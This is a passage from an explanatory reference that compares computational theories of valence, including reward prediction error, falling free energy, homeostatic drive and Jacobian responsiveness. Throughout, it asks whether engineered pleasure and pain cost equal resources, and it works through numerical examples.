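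Daswani and Leike show more generally, in Proposition 5, that an agent that knows its world has an expected prediction error of zero whatever it does, because its estimates already include everything it could expect to happen. They connect this to the hedonic treadmill, the idea that people return to their usual level of happiness after large gains and losses. They cite research on lottery winners, accident victims and people who marry or divorce, most of which found such a return. They admit that their definition doesn't explain why people's usual levels differ.

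An engineer who wants lasting valence therefore has to keep the agent's predictions wrong, for example by resetting its memory. If the agent with the daily reward of 10 goes back to predicting 0 after every tenth reward, its errors add up to about 65 per cycle, or 6.5 per day. If it goes back to predicting 20, they add up to about −65. Both resets take one write to memory every ten days.

Another way is to stop the agent from learning. If its value estimate is fixed at V, its error is r − (1 − γ)V. Daswani and Leike point out that the error is positive at every step if V is below r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the lowest possible reward. By the same reasoning, it is always negative if V is above r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the highest possible reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the thresholds are −10 and 10.

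| Frozen value estimate | Error at the lowest reward (−1) | Error at the highest reward (1) |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 20 | −3 | −1 |

The machines in the first and last rows perform the same operations on the same hardware, so permanent pleasure takes as much computation and energy as permanent pain. Maintaining either state requires only the energy to keep the machine running. Freezing the estimate at −2,000 instead of −20 would raise every error by 198 with no extra computation. As with adding a constant to the rewards, this makes intense bliss suspiciously easy to produce.

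Daswani and Leike note that an agent with such an estimate wouldn't act sensibly. Hedonium doesn't need to act, but a functionalist may still object that the machine feels nothing. In an ordinary agent, a positive error raises the estimate and makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did, but in the frozen machine it changes nothing. If an error counts as valence only when the agent learns from it, the designer would have to let the agent learn and then reset it, which again takes the same resources for pleasure and pain.

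A third design keeps learning indefinitely without a reset. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and adjusts its estimate by 5 per cent of each positive error and 20 per cent of each negative one. Its estimate fluctuates around 2, where the upward corrections (5 per cent of 8) balance the downward ones (20 per cent of 2). Its average error is therefore (8 − 2)/2 = 3. Swapping the two learning rates moves the balance point to 8 and the average error to −3. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves that unequal learning rates of this kind lead to a stable estimate that generally differs from the average reward, and claims that reward learning in the brain is unequal in the same way.

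For this agent, a sign-reversing map has to swap the learning rates as well as negate the rewards and estimates. If the rewards become 0 or −10 but the learning rates stay the same, the estimate moves around −8 and the average error is still 3. Under the pure error theory, an agent that learns fast from bad surprises therefore feels good on average even in a world that contains only punishments. This may count against the theory. *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (2025) discusses a proposed link between depression and separate learning rates for positive and negative errors. If depressed people learn faster from bad surprises, the theory implies that this trait makes them happier.

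### Agents that judge themselves against the best

Daswani and Leike's Proposition 6 seems to imply that pain outweighs pleasure for some agents. If an agent has learned how much reward the best possible behaviour would bring, but sometimes does something else in order to explore, its expected error is zero or less. For example, if the best action in some situation is worth 10, and one time in ten the agent takes an action worth 4, its average error is 0.1 × (4 − 10) = −0.6. Daswani and Leike infer that agents trained by Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best behaviour, are less happy than agents trained by SARSA, which estimates the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including exploration.

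This depends on which error one counts. Q-learning keeps a separate estimate for each action and compares the result with the estimate for the action the agent took. If an agent knows that an action is worth 4 and takes it, the error Q-learning uses to update its estimate is zero on average. The −0.6 appears only if one compares the result with the 10 the agent could have had, and that difference is closer to regret than to surprise.

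Proposition 6 also has a counterpart, in which an agent that compares its life with the worst possible behaviour has an expected error of zero or more. A program can find the lowest value in a list as easily as the highest. Engineers prefer to estimate the best behaviour because they want agents that act well. A builder of hedonium has no such reason, so Proposition 6 doesn't make D greater than H.

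In another of Daswani and Leike's examples, pessimism keeps an agent from pleasure. The agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or take a reward of −1 to move to a place where it can get 2 at every step. A slightly pessimistic agent never moves, so its rewards and errors are all zero. A slightly optimistic one moves, has an error of about −1 and then has a series of positive errors that start near 2 and shrink as it learns. With the example's discount factor of 0.5 and learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for the new place rises from about 0 to 4, so the positive errors add up to about 40.

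If every reward changes sign, the optimistic agent gets 1 for moving and then −2 at every step. Its errors would add up to about −40 if it stayed, but an agent that can leave will do so as soon as it estimates that staying is worse than leaving. To get the full −40, a designer has to prevent the agent from leaving, just as agents in the reward theory have to be prevented from switching themselves off.

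### Dopamine neurons and signed numbers

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in a burst when an outcome is better than predicted and fire less than usual when it is worse. Their resting rate is only a few spikes per second. If a neuron rests at 5 spikes per second and can reach 30 in a burst, its rate can rise by 25 but fall by only 5. If these changes were a literal scale of valence, the neuron could signal pleasures five times as strong as its pains. Most people would say instead that the worst human experiences are more intense than the best.

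The brain may therefore signal bad surprises in other ways. The pause in firing can last longer when the error is larger, and other neurons may respond to bad outcomes, as in the model that treats dopamine and serotonin as opponents. Rutledge and colleagues cite Hart and colleagues (2014), who reported that dopamine release in one region of the rat brain tracks positive and negative errors symmetrically. Other neurons may thus receive a more balanced signal than the firing rate suggests.

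It is also unclear how closely dopamine follows valence. Blain and Rutledge report that in an earlier gambling study, a drug that boosts dopamine made people happier about small wins, but its effects were limited to rewards. Rutledge and colleagues note that raising dopamine alone doesn't improve overall mood. They found that activity in the ventral striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons, correlated with later happiness, but they didn't find that it mediated the effect of prediction errors on happiness.

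Most learning programs don't have the neuron's limit on negative errors, because they use floating-point numbers, which have a separate bit for the sign and so can go equally far in both directions. A designer could reproduce the limit by storing errors as whole numbers from 0 to 255 with neutral at 5, and could remove most of it by moving neutral to the middle of the range.

On hardware that uses energy for every spike, this choice could also affect energy use. With a resting rate of 5 spikes per second, an error of +5 takes ten spikes per second and an error of −5 takes none, so pain uses less energy. But a designer could reverse the code, as with the chip that used more energy to store 1s, so neither pleasure nor pain inherently uses less.

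### Pain that comes as no surprise

The pure error theory implies that a fully expected pain doesn't hurt. If the agent in the earlier example got a burn in the kitchen instead of a meal, its third burn would be neutral. The blog post *Do reinforcement learning systems feel pain or pleasure?* (2016) objects that the strength of a pain or pleasure depends only loosely on what a person expected, and that anticipation sometimes makes it stronger. For example, a patient who has the same injection every week still winces. The post suggests that reward predictions have more to do with wanting something than with liking it, and that people can enjoy something they fully expected without learning anything from it.

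The theory can explain the patient's dread, because a letter confirming the appointment lowers the value estimate in advance. But it also implies that a fully expected needle doesn't feel bad when it goes in. A defender could reply that nobody predicts pain perfectly from moment to moment, so a throbbing tooth hurts more than expected in one second and less in the next. In someone who has learned how the tooth behaves, however, these errors average out to zero, so the theory implies that an hour of toothache would contain as much pleasure as pain.

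A better defence is that the estimate that matters is separate from a person's conscious expectation. Some part of the brain might keep predicting an undamaged body, however often that prediction fails. The estimate would then be frozen too high, as in the last row of the table, and chronic pain could last while the pleasure of a pay rise fades. This would be a fact about how animals evolved, and it gives no reason to think that D is greater than H, because an engineer could just as easily freeze an estimate too low. But this defence would make the theory very hard to test, because a supporter could propose another frozen estimate whenever a feeling fails to fade.

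A simpler option is to let valence depend on reward as well as prediction error. This fits Daswani and Leike's distinction between pleasure and happiness, and the mixture that Parr and colleagues found. Suppose valence is half the reward plus the whole error. When an agent's reward rises from 0 to 5, its valence jumps to 7.5, then falls to 2.5 and stays there as long as the reward does. If the reward falls to −5 instead, valence drops to −7.5 and then settles at −2.5. The lasting part needs no further prediction errors to sustain it, whether it is positive or negative, but it brings back the zero-point problem, because adding a constant to every reward changes the lasting valence.

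## Valence as the rate at which prediction error falls

Another group of theories identifies valence with how fast an agent's prediction errors shrink or grow. The agent feels good while its predictions are improving, bad while they are getting worse, and neutral while their accuracy stays the same. Shifting the error scale doesn't move this neutral point, because adding 5 to every error doesn't change how fast the errors fall. But these theories make it hard for any feeling to last, because it ends when the errors stop changing.

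### Prediction error and free energy

These theories come from predictive processing, which holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from its prediction errors. The predictions form a hierarchy, with lower levels predicting fast-changing details such as sounds and edges, and higher levels predicting slower, more abstract things such as being among friends. An agent can reduce an error by changing its prediction or by changing the world. For example, someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can revise the expectation or put on a jumper.

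Unlike a reward prediction error, a sensory prediction error has a size but no sign. Finding £100 in a coat pocket and finding a wasp there may be equally unexpected, so we can't tell from the size of the error which feels good. The theories therefore define valence by whether the error is rising or falling.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues measure the mismatch as free energy, an upper bound on how surprising the inputs are under the agent's own model:

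free energy = divergence + surprise.

Surprise, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the input. An input with a probability of 1 in 403 has a surprise of about 6 nats, and one with a probability of 37 per cent about 1 nat. Divergence measures how far the agent's beliefs about the causes of its input are from the best beliefs its model allows. It is never negative, so free energy can't fall below surprise, as Yanagisawa (2020) points out in *Information-Theoretic Free Energy as Emotion Potential*.

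### Falling free energy

Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define valence as the rate at which free energy, F, falls:

valence = −dF/dt, or, in separate steps, F(previous step) − F(this step).

The definition of valence as the rate at which prediction error falls can explain pleasant surprises if it is applied separately to each level of the hierarchy. When an old friend who moved far away appears at the door, the sight violates low-level expectations about where the friend is, which is unpleasant. It also fulfils a more abstract expectation of being close to loved ones, which is pleasant.

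Several emotions then depend on whether the change in free energy is speeding up or slowing down. An agent feels hope when free energy is falling faster and faster, and happiness when the fall is slowing. It feels fear when free energy is rising faster and faster, and unhappiness when the rise is slowing. To get from a negative emotion to a positive one, an agent has to pass through relief, the moment when free energy stops rising and begins to fall.

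Joffily and Coricelli also propose that negative valence raises an agent's learning rate and positive valence lowers it. If the agent's predictions suddenly get worse, the world has probably changed, so the agent should trust its old beliefs less and learn faster. They tried this on a simulated slot machine that paid $1 or nothing on each of 320 plays. The chance of winning was 0.5 for the first 100 plays, then alternated between 0.9 and 0.1 every 20 plays, then returned to 0.5 for the last 100.

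An agent that ignored valence settled on an estimate of 0.5 and missed every change. An agent that adjusted its learning rate to its valence followed the changes closely and behaved much like a more complicated agent that explicitly estimated how changeable the machine was. The simulation shows that the rate of change in prediction error is a useful signal for a learner, but it can't show that the signal feels like anything.

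Van de Cruys (2017), in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, proposes nearly the same definition, with prediction error in place of free energy. He treats hunger as an error relative to what the body expects, so a meal gives a hungrier person more pleasure because it removes more error. He also cites experiments with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that may itself name a different colour. Indirect measures suggested that mismatched words felt unpleasant at first, but that solving them felt better than solving matching ones. This fits the theory, since there was more error to remove. The theory also implies the much stronger claim that the initial displeasure is as large as the extra pleasure afterwards.

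Van de Cruys finds further support in monkeys that worked for a cue revealing which reward was coming, even though the cue did not affect the reward. The monkeys evidently wanted to reduce their uncertainty, but it is harder to tell whether they enjoyed doing so.

### How much pleasure a fall can yield

The cost of pleasure and pain in Joffily and Coricelli's version follows from adding up the steps. This derivation is this reference's own. Each step contributes the previous free energy minus the new one, so all the values in between cancel:

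total valence = F(start) − F(end).

Suppose an agent hears a strange hum that its model gives a probability of about 1 in 403. If its beliefs are as good as the model allows, its free energy is 6 nats. As it gradually learns that the fridge hums, its free energy falls to 1 nat, so the total valence is 5, however long the learning takes. At most 1 more unit is available, because no probability can be greater than 1 and so surprise can't fall below zero. In an unpredictable world the agent may not be able to gain even that unit, since every toss of a fair coin has a surprise of 0.69 nats. There is no fixed limit on how far free energy can rise. An input with a probability of one in a trillion would raise it from 1 nat to about 27.6, for a total valence of −26.6.

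Surprise has a lower limit of zero only for discrete outcomes, such as a hum or no hum. For a continuous measurement such as temperature, the model gives a probability density, which can be greater than 1, so surprise can be negative.

With discrete outcomes, a mind that already predicts well can reduce its prediction error only a little but increase it a lot. A designer, however, can choose where the mind starts. A fall in free energy from 1,000 nats to 0 yields 1,000 units of pleasure, the same as the amount of pain from a rise from 0 to 1,000. The possible totals of pleasure and pain are therefore symmetric for a run of any fixed length. The symmetry fails only in a run that never ends, because free energy could in principle rise by 1 nat per step forever but couldn't fall forever at that rate. On a real machine the rise would also stop eventually. A standard 64-bit signed integer could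 count up from 0 at a billion steps per second for about 292 years before reaching its maximum, and a designer could equally start at that maximum and count down.

Pleasure and pain add up to zero over each cycle in a mind that keeps returning to the same free energy. If someone replaces the fridge and the agent's free energy goes back up to 6, the rise produces 5 units of pain, which cancel the earlier pleasure. The same is true at each level of the hierarchy, so the total is still zero even if some levels count for more than others.

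A designer can avoid this by erasing the agent's stored free energy value before each cycle restarts. Suppose free energy falls from 6 to 1 within each cycle. The agent registers the fall but never the rise back to 6, so its valence totals +5 per cycle. If free energy instead rises from 1 to 6 within each cycle, the total is −5. Both designs take the same number of operations.

Something similar might happen without a designer. Van de Cruys argues that brains compare errors only within one domain. He quotes a warning by the roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues that a robot without this restriction could reward itself for turning from a leaf in the wind, which is hard to predict, to a white wall. If changing the subject doesn't count as a rise or fall in error, someone who moves from one solvable puzzle to the next could enjoy every solution without feeling bad about the confusion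 at the start. Someone who always gave up just as things became confusing would feel only the displeasure of rising error.

If an agent's predictions are fixed, each input always produces the same free energy, so playing the inputs in reverse order exactly reverses the valence. This doesn't work for an agent that learns. For example, a steady hum is the same forwards and backwards, and a learner's free energy falls either way. Repetition is enough to give a learner pleasure, at least until it has nothing left to learn, whereas pain requires something to change. Producing pleasure and producing pain therefore call for different designs, but random changes are easy to supply.

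### When rises and falls don't feel equal

So far we have assumed that the feeling is proportional to the rate, which means a fall twice as fast feels twice as good. If the feeling isn't proportional to the rate, a cycle can have a net valence. In the table below, free energy moves between 6 and 1 in two ways, and each column uses a different rule to turn the rate into a feeling.

| Cycle | Proportional | Square of the rate, sign kept | Square root of the rate, sign kept | Rises count 1.7 times |
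|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fall of 5, then five rises of 1 | 0 | 20 | −2.8 | −3.5 |
| Five falls of 1, then one rise of 5 | 0 | −20 | 2.8 | −3.5 |

If fast changes have a disproportionate effect, as in the squared column, sudden relief followed by slow decline is pleasant overall, and slow improvement followed by sudden disaster is equally unpleasant. In the square root column, the cycle with slow improvement is the pleasant one. In both columns, reversing the order of the cycle reverses the sign of the total, so lasting pleasure and lasting pain take equal resources.

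The last column uses the weight that Daswani and Leike gave to losses when they fitted their model of happiness to the phone data. With that weight, every cycle is unpleasant, whatever its order or pace, and an agent can do no better in the long run than avoid change. Even a weight of 1.01 would rule out lasting pleasure while allowing lasting pain, unless the designer wiped the agent's record between cycles. If falls in prediction error had the extra weight instead, every cycle would be pleasant. Whether lasting pleasure or lasting pain is possible therefore depends on a difference in weight that Carrillo and colleagues' mood study couldn't reliably detect.

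### Progress compared with expected progress

Van de Cruys suggests that people also predict how fast their errors will shrink, and that intense emotions occur when the errors change in an unexpected way. He draws on the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier, who described emotion as a way of monitoring how fast a person closes the gap between a goal and reality. In its simplest form, the idea is

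valence = actual rate of fall − expected rate of fall.

A student whose errors fall by 1 a day feels good if she expected no progress, but bad if she expected them to fall by 2. The simpler theory can't explain this familiar frustration, because her errors are still falling.

The comparison also changes the result for closed cycles. If the expected rate, e, stays fixed over T steps, then

total valence = F(start) − F(end) − eT.

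Suppose free energy never changes. An agent that always expects it to rise by 1 per step (e = −1) has a valence of 1 at every step, while an agent that always expects it to fall by 1 has a valence of −1. After 1,000 steps, their total valences are 1,000 and −1,000, and each agent has stored one number and performed one extra subtraction per step. Pleasure and pain therefore take the same amount of computation, and neither needs anything more to sustain it.

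As with frozen value estimates, intense pleasure is suspiciously easy to produce here, since changing the expected rate e from −1 to −1,000 makes it a thousand times stronger. The agent would even enjoy its predictions getting worse, as long as they got worse more slowly than it expected. If it instead learns from experience what rate to expect, its valence fades to zero whether it began positive or negative, as it does when an agent measures reward against a learned average.

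### Confidence and preferences

Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Deeply Felt Affect*, connect valence to an agent's confidence in its own model of how to act. Their agent considers several plans and estimates an expected free energy, G, for each, with lower values being better. New evidence changes the probability that the agent gives to each plan. Hesp and colleagues call the resulting update to its confidence "affective charge". In the standard mathematics of such agents, this is

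affective charge = sum over plans of (old probability − new probability) × G.

Suppose two plans have G values of 1 and 3 and are equally likely at first, so the average is 2. If new evidence raises the probability of the better plan to 0.8, the average falls to 1.4 and the charge is 0.6. If the evidence raises the probability of the worse plan to 0.8, the charge is −0.6.

Hesp and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated agent in a T-maze, which has a left and a right arm. The agent had to learn where the reward was, and then the reward moved. According to the summary in *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion* (Pattisapu, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024), positive valence made the agent take more risks, and the move produced negative valence and more cautious exploration.

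In this version, valence could be either affective charge or the agent's overall expected confidence. Affective charge is a change, and it disappears when the agent has nothing new to learn. But the agent infers whether it is in a good or bad state from its expected confidence, which can stay high or low indefinitely. If felt valence follows the level of confidence, lasting pleasure and lasting pain are both possible. The range of valence then depends on how the designer measures confidence. With neutral at 1, confidences of 4 and ¼ are equally far from neutral on a logarithmic scale, but on a linear scale the distances are 3 and ¾.

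People can also feel bad while being confident about what to do. Someone with a hand in scalding water is in pain despite having no doubt about how to act.

Pattisapu and colleagues propose a definition closer to reward prediction error. Their model places emotions on a circle with two dimensions: arousal, which is the agent's uncertainty about the world, and valence, which is

valence = utility − expected utility.

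The utility of an observation is the logarithm of its probability under the agent's preferences. If that probability is 0.9 for seeing a lost object and 0.1 for not seeing it, the utilities are about −0.11 and −2.30. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it will see the object has a valence of 0.11 if it does and −2.09 if it doesn't. An agent that thinks the chance is 5 per cent has a valence of 2.09 if it sees the object and −0.11 if it doesn't.

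Pattisapu and colleagues point out that their formula resembles a reward prediction error, but it leaves out the agent's forecast of later utility. In Daswani and Leike's terms, it includes payout but not good news. Under this formula, the passenger Mary in Daswani and Leike's example would still enjoy her free drink, but news of the engine failure would feel bad only if she disliked hearing such news for its own sake.

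In this version, a designer can reverse the sign of every valence without changing its size by replacing each preferred probability with its reciprocal and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This is again this reference's own derivation. In the example, the change swaps 0.9 and 0.1. The rescaling adds the same constant to utility and expected utility, so it cancels. The reversal holds as long as the agent's observations and predictions stay the same, but an agent that chooses where to look would start to avoid the object.

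In the simulation, an agent moved between connected locations in search of an object. If it knew where the object was, it stayed calm throughout. If it was confident but wrong, it became angry when it reached the empty location and relaxed once it found the object elsewhere. Two further agents searched for an object that was not there. The one that had "not here" among its possible beliefs ended up calm, while the one that could not represent the object's absence swung between anger and depression.

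The second agent shows how a fixed high expectation can keep producing negative valence. An agent that kept finding the object but could never learn to expect it would instead keep having positive valence. With the numbers above, an agent whose expectation is fixed at 95 per cent and who never sees the object has a valence of −2.09 each time, and one whose expectation is fixed at 5 per cent and who always sees it has 2.09.

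### Constant pain and constant contentment

Joffily and Coricelli accept that constant free energy is neutral, whether the agent's surprise is low or high. An unchanging toothache should therefore stop feeling bad, and a quiet, contented afternoon should not feel good. This is the most serious objection to the simple rate theory, because chronic pain and contentment seem to be clear cases of valence.

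A defender of the theory can partly accept this implication about contentment. Van de Cruys observes that habits bring little pleasure, although interrupting them is unpleasant, and that people often lose interest in a goal as they get close to it. Both observations fit the theory. A mind with no bodily needs in a dark, silent room would have almost nothing to predict, and it isn't obvious that it would be happy.

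Chronic pain is harder for the theory to explain. Van de Cruys argues that pain never becomes an expected state at every level of the hierarchy, because tissue damage violates the body's built-in expectation of staying intact. This explains why the error stays large but not why it keeps feeling bad, since on his definition an error has valence only while it is changing. The argument works better in the version that compares the rate of error reduction with an expected rate. If part of the brain always expects the damage to heal and it never does, progress is always slower than expected and the pain can last.

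Another defence is that free energy may be constant at one level while it changes at another. Joffily and Coricelli describe a pedestrian who sees a cyclist about to hit them. The bicycle moves as the pedestrian predicts, which is pleasant at one level, but it increasingly violates the expectation of walking safely, which is unpleasant at another. This may well be right about the cyclist, but it helps less with the toothache, since some level would have to keep getting worse for as long as the pain lasts. Another problem is that theorists could explain any feeling by choosing a suitable level afterwards. Joffily and Coricelli reply that researchers should test the theory with a particular model of the agent's predictions, which would mean fixing the levels in advance.

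Their own model also contains a constant that they call mood, a lasting valence with no particular object. It makes the agent permanently more or less confident in its beliefs, and the agent with the slot machine needed a slightly negative mood to track the changes well. But the programmer chooses this constant rather than deriving it from the rate of change, and 0.13 takes no more computation than −0.13. *What is mood?* (2018) offers a more principled source of lasting feelings by linking positive valence to precise beliefs about the results of one's actions, and negative valence to a loss of precision and a sense of helplessness. This would explain why pain that nobody can relieve is so distressing, but not why a mild, familiar and easily treated headache hurts.

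*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* (2025) extends these ideas to inquiry, which it describes as a cycle driven by fluctuations in free energy. People notice something surprising, guess at a cause and test the guess. On the simple rate theory, a cycle that ends at the free energy where it began has no net pleasure, which makes it hard to explain why people start such cycles voluntarily. They may do so because they end up predicting better than before, or because they enjoy making progress faster than they expected.

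Ushio, Onishi and Yanagisawa (2026), in *Free Energy-Based Modeling of Emotional Dynamics in Video Advertisements*, calculated indices of pleasantness and surprise for 1,059 food advertisements, each 15 seconds long. They also simulated repeated viewing to see how the indices would decline. They didn't compare the indices with viewers' ratings or bodily responses, so their results can't show whether the calculated pleasantness matches what anyone felt, or whether a feeling can outlast the change that caused it.

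The objection would not apply if valence depended on the level of free energy as well as its rate of change. Yanagisawa's 2020 paper defends a theory of this kind, in which people like moderate novelty and complexity but dislike too little or too much. He asked 20 students to rate 48 butterfly outlines, and a curve that peaked in the middle fitted their ratings of beauty far better than a straight line. These ratings are limited evidence about pain, but the theory allows an unchanging experience to feel good or bad.

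If valence depended on the level of free energy, pleasure and pain could also differ in range again. Suppose valence is 3 minus free energy. With discrete outcomes, the best possible state has a valence of 3, while a state with a free energy of 100 has a valence of −97. Both can last forever on the same hardware and with the same amount of computation, so D would be far greater than H. If a designer could raise the neutral point from 3 to 1,000, the range of pleasure would be much larger, but it isn't clear that the mind would feel any better.

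## Valence as movement towards or away from a set point or death

A thirsty person enjoys a glass of water far more than someone who has just drunk two. Some theories generalise from such cases and tie valence to an organism's needs. They provide the strongest argument that pain can be more extreme than pleasure, because a need can keep growing but relief is limited by the size of the need.

### Reward as a shrinking need

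Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other quantities close to their set points. They define an animal's drive as its distance from those set points:

drive = (sum over quantities of |set point − current value|ⁿ)^(1/m).

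The constants n and m control how much large distances count and how different needs combine. An outcome's reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = drive before − drive after.

Keramati and Gutkin define reward, not felt pleasure, so treating their formula as a theory of valence requires a further step.

If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive for a single quantity is the square of its distance from the set point. Suppose an animal's energy store has a set point of 50. At 40 its drive is 100, and a snack that adds 1 unit lowers the drive to 81, so the reward is 19. At 49 the same snack gives a reward of 1, and at 50 it gives −1 because it takes the store past the set point. An unmet need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. If the animal is 10 units short of both food and water, its drive is the square root of 20,000, or about 141. A meal that makes up the whole food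 shortage lowers the drive to 100, so the reward is about 41. The same meal would give a reward of 100 if the animal weren't thirsty.

The rewards on the way to the set point add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, as they did for falling free energy. Since drive can't fall below zero, an animal that starts with a drive of 100 can get a total reward of at most 100, and one that starts at its set point can get at most zero. The formula doesn't limit how far drive can rise, but in a real animal death does. Keramati and Gutkin give the example of a body temperature above 45°C, from which no organism recovers.

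Discounting doesn't raise the limit. They show that

total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × (discounted sum of later drives).

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a starting drive of 100, an animal that reaches its set point in one step gets a reward of 100. If it takes two equal steps, it gets 50 + 0.9 × 50 = 95. An animal that starts at its set point, goes hungry until its drive is 100 and then eats until it is back at its set point gets −100 + 0.9 × 100 = −10. Keramati and Gutkin use discounting to explain why animals correct their deficits quickly. Someone adding up pleasure and pain over a whole life has no obvious reason to discount the later part, and without discounting, the animal that goes hungry and then eats has a total of zero.

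### Getting round the limit

The limit assumes that the set point is fixed. Suppose a designer raises it from 50 to 60 while the store is at 50. The drive jumps from 0 to 100. If the agent compares its new drive with the old one, it gets a reward of −100 at once and 100 when it has filled the store to 60, so raising the set point adds no net reward. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that something similar may happen in drug addiction, where a rising set point could explain tolerance.

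An agent could instead recalculate its earlier drive using the new set point. Moving the set point then has no effect on reward, and filling the store still gives a reward of 100. The designer can return the set point to 50, again without affecting reward, and the agent receives another 100 as the store runs down. The same operations in a different order produce lasting pain. The store drifts 10 units from the set point, which gives a reward of −100, and the designer then moves the set point to the store's current level.

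False signals can also bypass the limit. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which thirsty animals could peck a key for water. They learned to peck if the water went into their mouths, but not if a tube carried it straight to their stomachs, although both routes quenched thirst equally well. The model explains this by calculating reward from what the animal senses. It also explains the appeal of saccharin, which has no calories but tastes as if it did.

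If a designer holds the agent's energy store at 40 and repeatedly signals a gain of 1 unit, the agent receives a reward of 19 each time. Holding the store at 41 and signalling a loss of 1 unit gives a reward of −19 each time. Pleasure and pain therefore take the same resources to produce. The agent with the pleasant signal stays hungry because its deficit never closes, but that matters only if the deficit itself feels bad, and in this model only changes in the deficit affect valence.

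*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors* applies this kind of reward to artificial agents, so designers can already build agents that use it. It is less clear whether brains use it too. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* explains dopamine signals with the model, but it lists observing the drive function as an open problem.

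### Movement away from death

In the October 2026 preprint *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, Balduzzi objects that modellers choose set points to suit themselves. He instead uses a reference point, roughly the system's death, that he thinks the system's own physics determines.

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry in the one Balduzzi uses is the amount by which one of the system's actions would change if one of its internal parameters, such as the strength of a connection between neurons, changed slightly. The size of the table is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so a system with just two entries, 3 and 4, has a size of 5. This is his measure of responsiveness. The terminal set contains all the states in which every entry is zero, so that the system can no longer respond at all. He then defines

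valence = rate of change of log(size of the Jacobian), counting only changes due to internal signals.

Internal signals include the activity of pain receptors, the body's readings of its energy reserve, and forecasts based on them. The restriction to internal signals explains why a general anaesthetic isn't terrifying. It moves a patient quickly towards the terminal set, but not through these signals. Likewise, a stroke can destroy a large part of the brain painlessly because brain tissue has no pain receptors.

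Suppose a single gain multiplies every entry in the table. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 lowers valence by log 2, or about 0.69 units, and halving it again to 0.25 lowers valence by another 0.69. If the gain can't exceed 1, recovery from 0.25 can raise valence by at most 1.39 units, but the gain can keep halving, and valence falls by 0.69 each time. From 0.5, raising the gain by 0.25 adds 0.41 units of valence, whereas lowering it by 0.25 removes 0.69. Balduzzi offers this asymmetry as an explanation of why bad events tend to affect people more than good ones.

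He tested the definition on a simulated body with an energy reserve, tissue that hazards can damage, and receptors. When he blocked the signal from the reserve, the body ran down but, by this definition, felt nothing. When he set the signal to half the true level, the body felt hungry at once. Removing the receptors made injuries painless, but the body then lost more tissue, as happens to children born unable to feel pain. Activating the receptors without an injury produced the equivalent of phantom pain.

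In a later experiment, the body learned how strongly its receptors should affect its activity. When Balduzzi trained it to preserve its reserve and tissue, it learned to rest after an injury, and injuries that took more energy to repair hurt more. He also trained a version to maximise the logarithm of its own responsiveness, and it became a "wirehead", which pursues a signal at the expense of what the signal is for. When injured, it became more active everywhere. This felt good at first, but it soon exhausted its reserve and lost the tissue, and its total valence fell far below that of the others.

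These results show that the definition can reproduce a range of familiar phenomena, but not that it is true, because the simulated body's valence is set by the definition. Balduzzi acknowledges that several of the results follow from his definitions and from settings he chose by hand. The theory is one author's untested hypothesis, though he lists findings that would count against it, such as damage that hurts without any signal, or pain that persists while its signals stay constant. To the second, which is the familiar objection from steady states, he answers that strong lasting pain tends to intensify as the pain pathway becomes more sensitive.

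### Which machines could feel anything

Balduzzi restricts valence to self-sustaining systems, which run down unless they act to prevent it. He concludes that language models have no valence, because nothing they do affects their external power supply and they have no internal signal of its state. He doesn't think they feel their training either, since the training signal is unrelated to keeping them running. A robot that recharges itself but works at full strength until its battery cuts out doesn't count as self-sustaining. A robot would be self-sustaining if it had learned to recharge and became gradually less responsive as it sensed its charge falling, but it would also have to be a single subject of experience to have valence.

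If he is right, each mind in hedonium would need a reserve that can run down, a signal that tracks its level and a way to refill it. Simple hardware running on mains power would not be enough. Dolorium would need the same equipment, so pleasure and pain would both take more resources to produce.

Whether pleasure has a ceiling also depends more on the model than on the definition. A logarithm has no upper limit, and each doubling of responsiveness adds the same 0.69 units that a halving removes. The limit of 1 applies only to the gain that represents the body's energy supply, and the wirehead got its early pleasure by raising a different gain. A standard 64-bit floating-point number that starts at 1 can double 1,023 times before it overflows, and halve 1,074 times before the next halving gives zero. A physical mind would run out of energy for its responses long before the thousandth doubling,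 so its pleasure presumably has some ceiling, but an engineer could start the mind well below it.

Pleasure and pain can use the same amount of energy even if the gain cannot exceed 1. A mind whose gain rises from 0.25 to 1 passes through the same levels as one whose gain falls from 1 to 0.25. If energy use depends only on the gain, both minds use the same amount, the first for 1.39 units of pleasure and the second for 1.39 units of pain. To repeat either run, a designer has to return the signal to its starting level without the mind feeling the change. Balduzzi's definition seems to allow this, since a signal that has no effect on responsiveness has no valence. The designer could disconnect the signal, reset it and reconnect it, which amounts to anaesthetising the mind between runs.

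The terminal set also limits pain. A mind that reaches it feels nothing, so a designer who wants pain to continue must keep the mind from reaching it. After 20 halvings, the gain is about a millionth of its original value. On Balduzzi's definition, the next halving hurts as much as the first, which is hard to believe of a mind that barely responds to anything. If a feeling instead counts for less when there is less of a mind to have it, we can multiply each small change in the logarithm of the gain by the gain at that moment. The total is then the change in the gain itself.

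| Change in gain | Valence on Balduzzi's definition | Valence weighted by gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.25 |
| 0.25 to 0.125 | −0.69 | −0.125 |
| 0.125 to 1 | 2.08 | 0.875 |

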